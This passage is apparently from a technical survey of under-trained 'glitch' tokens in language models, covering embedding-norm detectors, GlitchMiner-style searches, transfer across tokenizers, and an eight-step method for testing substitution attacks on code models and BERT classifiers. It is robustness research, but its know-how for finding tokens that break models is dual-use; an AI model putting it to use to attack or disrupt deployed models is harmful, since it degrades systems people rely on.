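With tied embeddings, where the rows of unseen tokens don't shrink in this way, Land and Bartolo use the direction of the row instead. They start from tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as reserved entries that the developers left unused, and average their output rows to get a vector u. The indicator for a token with output row e is the cosine distance

C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

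A small distance between a token's output embedding and those of known unused tokens suggests that the token is under-trained, because training pushes the output embeddings of all tokens that are never the correct prediction in a similar direction. This indicator also works for models with untied embeddings, but it requires a list of unused tokens.

The norm of a token's input embedding depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo used none, so Land and Bartolo say an output-based indicator is necessary for that model. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to the weights used in a given step. Their under-trained tokens don't have norms near zero, but a low norm is still a good predictor of under-training.

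To confirm the candidates, Land and Bartolo test the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores using three prompts. One shows a device that repeats its input, one asks what the token means, and one repeats the token several times and lets the model continue. They leave out tokens that normal text can't produce and tokens that contain only part of a character. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and they count a candidate as confirmed if its probability always stays below 1%.

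### How many flagged tokens fail

The table shows the results for ten of the models.

| Model | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | untied | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | untied | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | untied | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | untied | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | untied | 968 | 128 | 13.2% |
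| Command R 35B | tied | 5,012 | 306 | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | tied | 999 | 49 | 4.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | untied | 639 | 20 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | untied | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |

The test always covers about 2% of the vocabulary, so a model with few under-trained tokens will have a low share of failing candidates even if the indicator works well. To judge the indicator, we need to know how many tokens outside the top 2% would also have failed the test.

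Land and Bartolo measured this on OLMo v1.7 by running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. Only 191 failed, so a random sample of 993 would contain about four of them. The 993 tokens with the lowest input norms contained 175 of the 191, or 92%. The four output-based indicators they tried did about equally well, finding 177 to 179.

This is much stronger evidence for an embedding-based proxy than the code2seq results, which compared only the average effect of whole lists. It also supplies the missing evidence that norm is related to frequency in transformers. In OLMo, whose training data is public, all the indicators, including the input norm, correlated strongly with token frequency over ten orders of magnitude.

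However, the test measures whether the model can produce a token, while a substitution attack depends on what the token does as input. The model computes a token's probability from its output row, so the test result partly depends on the same row as any indicator based on it. The input norm avoids this circularity, but a token missing from the training text has untrained input and output rows, and the prompts don't reveal which one causes the failure. The start-of-text marker in the hybrid model Jamba shows how far input and output can differ. Its embedding shows that it occurred in training, but the model gave it a probability of only about 10⁻⁸, presumably because it serves only as input.

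### Whether this contradicts the code2seq results

Tokens with almost no training cause striking failures in language models. In code2seq, by contrast, rarely seen tokens seemed to have little influence, and a single random token slightly raised the Java-small model's F1.

The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of impact. Suppose an under-trained token carries no information. Using it as a variable name removes one clue among many, and code2seq can often predict the method's name from the others, so F1 may hardly change. In a repetition test, the language model has to output the token itself, so it can only guess.

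The architectures also differ. code2seq outputs only a short name, while a language model writes free text and takes each word it has written as input for the next, so one misreading can ruin a whole answer. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2's internal activations on glitch tokens and normal tokens and found the largest differences in layers 19 to 31, the ones nearest the output.

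*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect on the token itself from the effect on everything else. It replaces a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string, so the text stays the same and only the embedding rows that enter the model change. The table shows average accuracy on five models, with 2,000 glitch tokens for each.

| Task | With the glitch token | After replacement |
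|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about an entity | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a string exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Completing a code identifier | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The replacement had much less effect on the surrounding text. Accuracy on questions about neighboring normal tokens changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The model's loss on the 32 tokens after the glitch token fell by 3.8% on average, so the glitch token had made the following text only slightly harder to predict. Most of the damage concerns the token itself, which fits the code2seq results.

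The gains in this comparison partly reflect how Tang and colleagues chose the replacements, which they selected for helping the model to repeat, spell and measure the string. They also count any token that fails one of these tasks as a glitch token, which includes many tokens with a fair amount of training. Some glitch tokens still carry some learned meaning. Asked about `fortawesome`, one model described a game about building forts, so it had apparently learned to associate the token with forts, although it recognized "fort awesome" as an icon library.

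No published experiment appears to have used under-trained tokens as variable names and measured a language model's accuracy on an unrelated part of the program. If the effect is as local as these results suggest, under-trained tokens would make poor substitutes in most attacks on code, except where the model has to write the variable's name in its answer.

### The count depends on the test

Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained, while other researchers report far more glitch tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts a token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts, while Zhang and colleagues use a single prompt. The table compares four counts for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo tested the base model, and the others tested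 the chat version.

| Test | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on three prompts, most suspicious 2% tested | 20 |
| Repetition fails under three prompts, 2,000 candidates tested | 532 |
| Repetition, spelling or counting fails, with examples in the prompt | about 2,300 |
| Repetition fails under one prompt without examples | 6,425 |

The detector used by Li and colleagues found 1,494 tokens, or 65% of the total, which gives the figure of 2,300. A single repetition prompt without examples produced almost three times as many failures as three tasks with examples, so many of the 6,425 tokens probably failed because of the prompt's wording rather than poor training.

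Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model failed at least one of the three tasks on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary, but repeated all but 7% to 10% of it correctly. These figures don't show that newer models have more under-trained tokens than older ones, because the tests include character fragments, which Land and Bartolo leave out, and a model can miscount the letters of a token that is common in its training data.

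### Same tokenizer, different glitch tokens

Li and colleagues found that the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which use the same tokenizer, had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a reported similarity of 33.56%. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which also share a tokenizer, had 1,827 in common, a similarity of 65.04%.

These percentages probably understate how useful one model's list is for another. If similarity means the number of shared glitch tokens divided by the number that fail on at least one of the models, the two Llama models have about 3,190 glitch tokens between them. By that definition, an average of about half of one model's list also fails on the other, compared with about 7% of random tokens. For the two GPT models, the same calculation gives almost 80%.

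Some of the disagreement comes from the broad definition, because a single miscounted letter can put a token on one list but not the other. But the number of severely under-trained tokens also varies between models with the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B were trained on the same data as their tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 such tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B and 14 in Pythia 6.7B. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has well over 170. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens, while Gemma 7B had 800.

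Glitch tokens also differ between newer models. Tang and colleagues found 22,026 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15,878 in the 70B version. Even if every glitch token in the larger model were also one in the smaller model, 28% of the smaller model's list would work normally on the larger one. A list made on one model therefore provides only candidates for another, and each token has to be retested for repetition. Fine-tuning may also change the list, so Tang and colleagues rebuild their table of replacements whenever the weights change.

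The list is useful only if the target has the same or a closely related tokenizer. Otherwise the string usually reaches the model as several normal tokens, as "Nitrome" did after the added space. Land and Bartolo's tests on closed models are consistent with this. They asked each model to reformat a Python list without changing the strings. Strings found in open models that use OpenAI's older tokenizer caused errors in all the OpenAI models before GPT-4o, which has a new tokenizer. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, whose tokenizer also seems to be different.

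### Detectors that use gradients or activations

GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token t and computes the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible answers. The gradient g of the entropy at the embedding of t then gives an estimate for any other token s:

H(s) ≈ H(t) + (e_s − e_t) · g

As in gradient attacks, this estimate is reliable only for nearby vectors, so GlitchMiner applies it only to the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to e_t. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy.

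Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators on ten models. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 and 2,000 tokens chosen by each method were glitch tokens.

| Model | Embeddings, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | Embeddings, first 2,000 | GlitchMiner, first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
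| Gemma-2-9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Average of all ten | 554 | 612 | 886 | 980 |

The embedding indicators found about 90% as many glitch tokens as GlitchMiner, although ranking by them doesn't require running the model. But on code2seq, a single token chosen by norm had about a fifth of the effect of one chosen by gradient.

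More than half of GlitchMiner's total lead comes from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, where Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 and 53 under-trained tokens. They confirmed thousands in the Qwen models, where the two methods are nearly equal. So embeddings seem to work as well as gradients when poor training causes the failures, while GlitchMiner also finds tokens that fail for other reasons.

GlitchHunter, the detector by Li and colleagues, also uses embeddings. It groups neighboring tokens into clusters, tests a sample from each and keeps the clusters that contain glitch tokens. In their own evaluation, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens. In their comparison, Wu and colleagues confirmed an average of only 41 of its first 1,000 tokens. GlitchHunter returns a set of tokens rather than a ranking, and the two papers define glitch tokens differently,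 but it is unclear whether these differences explain the gap.

GlitchProber runs the model on a small sample of tokens already labeled as normal or glitch tokens, records attention weights and other internal activations, and trains a classifier on them to label the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1, a measure of how well it separates glitch tokens from normal ones, was 0.86 over five models. For comparison, calling every token in Llama 2 a glitch token would give an F1 of about 0.33 under the single-prompt definition. Zhang and colleagues also report that GlitchProber took about 40% less time than earlier methods. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs labeled examples, so no direct test compares activations with embedding norms on the same list of tokens.

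Testing the whole vocabulary avoids the need for a detector but takes many more queries. For Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues' three tasks require about 745,000 prompts. Ranking tokens by their embeddings and testing the top 2% with three prompts each would take about 15,000. That would cover only about 5,000 tokens, so it could find at most 17% of the 29,451 that failed in their test. Ranking by embeddings is useful for finding tokens the model hardly saw in training, but not for finding every token it handles badly.

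## How to test whether a score finds high-impact tokens

Most experiments with norm and frequency lists report one average for a whole list. Land and Bartolo's check on OLMo was more informative, because they tried every eligible token and could count how many of the failures each indicator had found. A similar test for substitutes takes eight steps, and each one prevents a particular mistake:

1. Decide which names the attack may use, and remove all other tokens from the vocabulary. If one list has to follow a stricter rule than another, the effect of the rule can look like a difference between the scores.
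2. Measure the impact of individual tokens by putting each one into many inputs at random positions. A few striking examples can make a token look effective when it rarely works.
3. Correlate impact with the score. A list can beat random tokens even if the order within it means nothing, so its success doesn't show that a higher score means a stronger token.
4. Compare the candidate list with the random-token control, using the same inputs, positions and form of name. Otherwise the score gets credit for damage that any renaming would do.
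5. Compare norm among tokens of similar frequency, and frequency among tokens of similar norm. If the two rise together, either can seem to predict impact when only the other does.
6. Choose the list length n on separate data. A length that works best on the test data may owe part of its lead to luck.
7. Repeat the test on models with different training data, architectures and tokenizers. A score that works on one model may depend on something peculiar to it.
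8. Repeat the random draws and report the spread. Without it, a chance difference between two lists can pass for a real one.

The same steps can help you judge a paper. Springer and colleagues, for example, ran the control and tried several models, but they chose n on the test data, didn't report the spread of their results, and measured individual tokens only in targeted attacks.

### Measuring one token's impact

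For a classifier, a token's impact can be the share of correct predictions that become wrong when the attack inserts the token. For a model that predicts method names, it can be the drop in F1. Every token should go into the same inputs at the same positions, so that no token is tested on easier cases than another.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured something close to this for about 20,000 words. For each of two BERT classifiers, one for news topics and one for film reviews, they put every word into every position of about 1,000 sentences and recorded which sentences it flipped to a wrong class. This took 197 hours on one GPU for the news classifier and 115 for the review classifier.

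They counted a sentence as flipped if the word succeeded in at least one position, which gives higher figures than placing the word at random would. For example, a word that flips a 32-word review at only one position gets full credit for that review, but a randomly placed substitution would succeed only 1 time in 32 on average.

A sample of tokens is enough to test a score. Trying 500 tokens on 1,000 inputs each takes half a million predictions. If a token flips 10% of its predictions, the standard error of its measured impact is about one percentage point. But 500 tokens drawn at random from the Java-small model's vocabulary would include only about seven of the top 1,000 by norm. A better sample draws half its tokens from the candidate list and half from the other tokens, with results reported separately for each group.

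Xu and colleagues also describe a faster method. It masks each position in turn, uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of every word, and tries the most promising words until a set number fail in a row. A second round tries words that have often worked on other sentences, and any word still untried is assumed to fail. The method is a poor test of the norm because its estimate contains the product e · g, which tends to be larger in magnitude for longer vectors. Words with long vectors would be tried more often and words with short vectors would more often be assumed to fail, so norm would seem to predict impact better than it does.

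It also helps to measure each token's impact separately on two halves of the inputs. If the high-impact tokens differ between the halves, a low correlation with the score may only reflect noise, and the test needs more inputs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Impact is the share of correct predictions that the token makes wrong. The norms come from model A, and we assume that model B's norms rank the six tokens in the same order.

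| Token | Norm | Frequency | Impact on A | Impact on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | 3.1 | 45,000 | 28% | 15% |
| `count` | 2.9 | 120,000 | 31% | 16% |
| `matrix` | 2.6 | 8,000 | 22% | 12% |
| `get` | 1.8 | 900,000 | 9% | 17% |
| `lemur` | 1.5 | 300 | 12% | 19% |
| `zorp` | 0.9 | 12 | 4% | 8% |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the tokens by score with their order by impact. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For m tokens without ties,

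ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m · (m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks. By norm, the tokens rank 1 to 6 from top to bottom. By impact on model A, their ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − 6 · 4 / (6 · 35) ≈ 0.89

The ranks by impact on model B are 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 and 6, which gives Σd² = 34 and a correlation of 0.03. For frequency, Σd² is 20 on both models.

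| Score | Correlation on A | Correlation on B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Frequency | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Norm predicts impact well on model A and not at all on model B, even though the tokens rank in the same order by norm in both. On model A, a candidate list of the top three tokens by norm has an average impact of 27.0%, compared with 17.7% for all six tokens. On model B, the list averages 14.3% and all six average 14.5%, so the list does no better than random choice.

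Frequency seems more dependable here, but six tokens are far too few to show that it is. If we shuffled the tokens at random, about one order in five would give a correlation of at least 0.43, and only 12 of the 720 possible orders would give at least 0.89.

The correlation between the two impact columns is only 0.14, so even if you measured every token on model A, you would learn little about their impact on model B. If the correlation were high, the tokens that worked on one model would also work on the other, and a failure to find them would be due to the score.

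### What an average hides

The F1 after an attack with a candidate list reflects the average impact of the tokens on the list, so a few strong tokens may have little effect on it if most of the others are weak. Xu and colleagues found that the average word could flip 9.1% of the news texts, while "Linux" could flip 49%. A list of "Linux" and 19 average words would have an average of 11.1%, only two points above the average for the whole vocabulary.

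The success rates of the targeted attacks in STRATA varied almost as much. The table shows 12 of the high-norm tokens that Springer and colleagues tried as targets on the Java-large model, with the share of methods in which each attack succeeded.

| Target | Success | Target | Success | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `redaction` | 70.5% | `outliers` | 62.4% | `mission` | 56.8% |
| `podam` | 45.3% | `wind` | 44.7% | `weld` | 42.4% |
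| `eternal` | 37.3% | `orderby` | 32.8% | `reentry` | 29.8% |
| `thursday` | 23.9% | `girth` | 21.5% | `ixor` | 16.4% |

With about 40,000 test methods, the standard error of each rate is at most about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to explain the differences between tokens. The three best tokens in the table average 63%, compared with 37.1% for the whole norm list. The paper doesn't give the norms of these tokens, so we can't tell whether the more successful ones also have longer vectors. Measuring the same rate for a few hundred tokens and plotting it against their norms would show whether they do.

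The opposite problem is that a few strong tokens can raise the average impact of an otherwise ordinary list. A report should therefore give the median impact as well as the average, and show whether the list still beats the control without its strongest 5% of tokens.

An average over inputs can also hide differences between classes. "Linux" presumably flips news texts to the technology class, so it can't flip many articles that already belong there. If the four topics are equally common and no technology article flips, an overall rate of 49% means the word flips about 65% of the other articles. The strongest words for film reviews were mostly negative ones such as "never", which should work mainly on positive reviews. A test set with few positive reviews would make these words look weak, so it helps to report impact for each class separately.

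### Separating norm from frequency

To find out whether norm predicts impact independently of frequency, divide the tokens into bands of similar frequency and compute the correlation within each band. Given a table `df` with one row per token, this code makes ten bands:

```python
import pandas as pd
from scipy.stats import spearmanr

df["band"] = pd.qcut(df["freq"].rank(method="first"), 10, labels=False)
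for band, group in df.groupby("band"):
    print(band, spearmanr(group["norm"], group["impact"]).statistic)
```

Swapping `freq` and `norm` tests frequency within bands of tokens with similar norms. Oyama and colleagues also grouped words by frequency to remove its effect from the relation between norm and information gain.

With 500 tokens, each of the ten bands contains 50, and a correlation based on 50 unrelated pairs is typically about 0.14 away from zero by chance. The average over all the bands is more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.05.

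If norm still predicts impact within the frequency bands, it contains information that the counts don't. Otherwise, a frequency list should work just as well, without access to the model's parameters. But the correlation can also disappear because the tokens in a band all have nearly the same norm, as the rarely trained tokens of code2seq do. The test therefore supports a conclusion only if norms vary within each band by more than a few percent.

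code2seq is useful for the reverse comparison because its embedding norms fall again for the most frequent tokens. A band of similar norms can therefore contain both very common tokens like `get` and much rarer ones. If the common tokens have less impact than the rarer ones, frequency matters beyond its relation to norm.

### Constraints on natural-looking names

The rule for which substitutes are acceptable can affect the results far more than the method of choosing them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two attacks on text classifiers. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the Genetic attack, but it also accepted looser synonyms. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new word, while the Genetic attack required at least 0.75.

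Morris and his co-authors then gave both search methods the same constraints and attacked a BERT model on 1,000 film reviews.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Under the same constraints, the Genetic attack's search had a higher success rate but needed at least 40 times as many queries. Its lead under the stricter constraints is small enough to be due to chance. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while switching the search method changed it by less than four.

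In attacks on code, a rule about which tokens a new name may contain can affect the norm list, the frequency list and the random control differently. For example, if the rule allows only tokens that occur in at least ten projects, nearly all of the most frequent tokens would pass, but it might exclude specialized high-norm tokens such as `podam` and would exclude most random ones. For a fair test, the attacker applies the rule to the whole vocabulary first, then takes the top n remaining tokens by each score and draws the control from the same remaining tokens. Filtering after ranking would leave lists of different lengths.

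The ten-project rule may make the control much stronger, because it would remove many of the tokens that training hardly changed. If the candidate list then no longer outperforms the control, the rule alone accounts for most of the score's earlier advantage.

It is also worth checking whether a constraint achieves its purpose. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbors of replaced words in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the text. Of the 30 candidates BERT predicted for a masked word, an average of 0.08 were.

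To test whether altered texts look natural, Morris and colleagues mixed them with real ones and asked people to tell them apart. The judges were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's original constraints and 58.8% with the stricter ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Programmers could do the same with original and renamed methods, and would immediately spot a name such as `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify`.

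### Other models and repeated runs

A good baseline for comparing models is a second copy of the same model, trained on the same data from a different random start. If the tokens' impacts on the two copies agree only moderately, we can't expect better agreement with a model that differs in more ways. After that, it is best to change the training data, the architecture and the tokenizer one at a time, so that we can tell which change caused a failure. If the new tokenizer splits some of the listed tokens, it is best to report those tokens separately.

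Which tokens have the most impact also depends on the task. Xu and colleagues used BERT models to classify both news topics and film reviews, but seven of the ten strongest words for news topics related to technology, while those for film reviews were mostly negative words. Correlations between a surrogate and a target, like the 0.55 to 0.88 that Wang and colleagues found for code search, therefore apply only to the task and kind of attack for which they were measured.

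Running the attack about ten times with both the list and the control shows how much the difference in their effects varies from run to run. Each run draws new substitutes and positions, but both attacks within a run use the same inputs and positions. If the list lowers F1 by 0.020 more than the control on average, but the difference ranges from −0.005 to 0.045, a single run could have favored either.

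Repeated runs on the same test set don't show how much the result depends on that set. This is a particular concern when all the methods come from one project, as in the Java experiments. With several test projects, one can leave out each in turn and check whether the list still beats the control. The data for choosing the list length n should also come from projects outside the test set, since otherwise n may suit the naming habits of the test projects.
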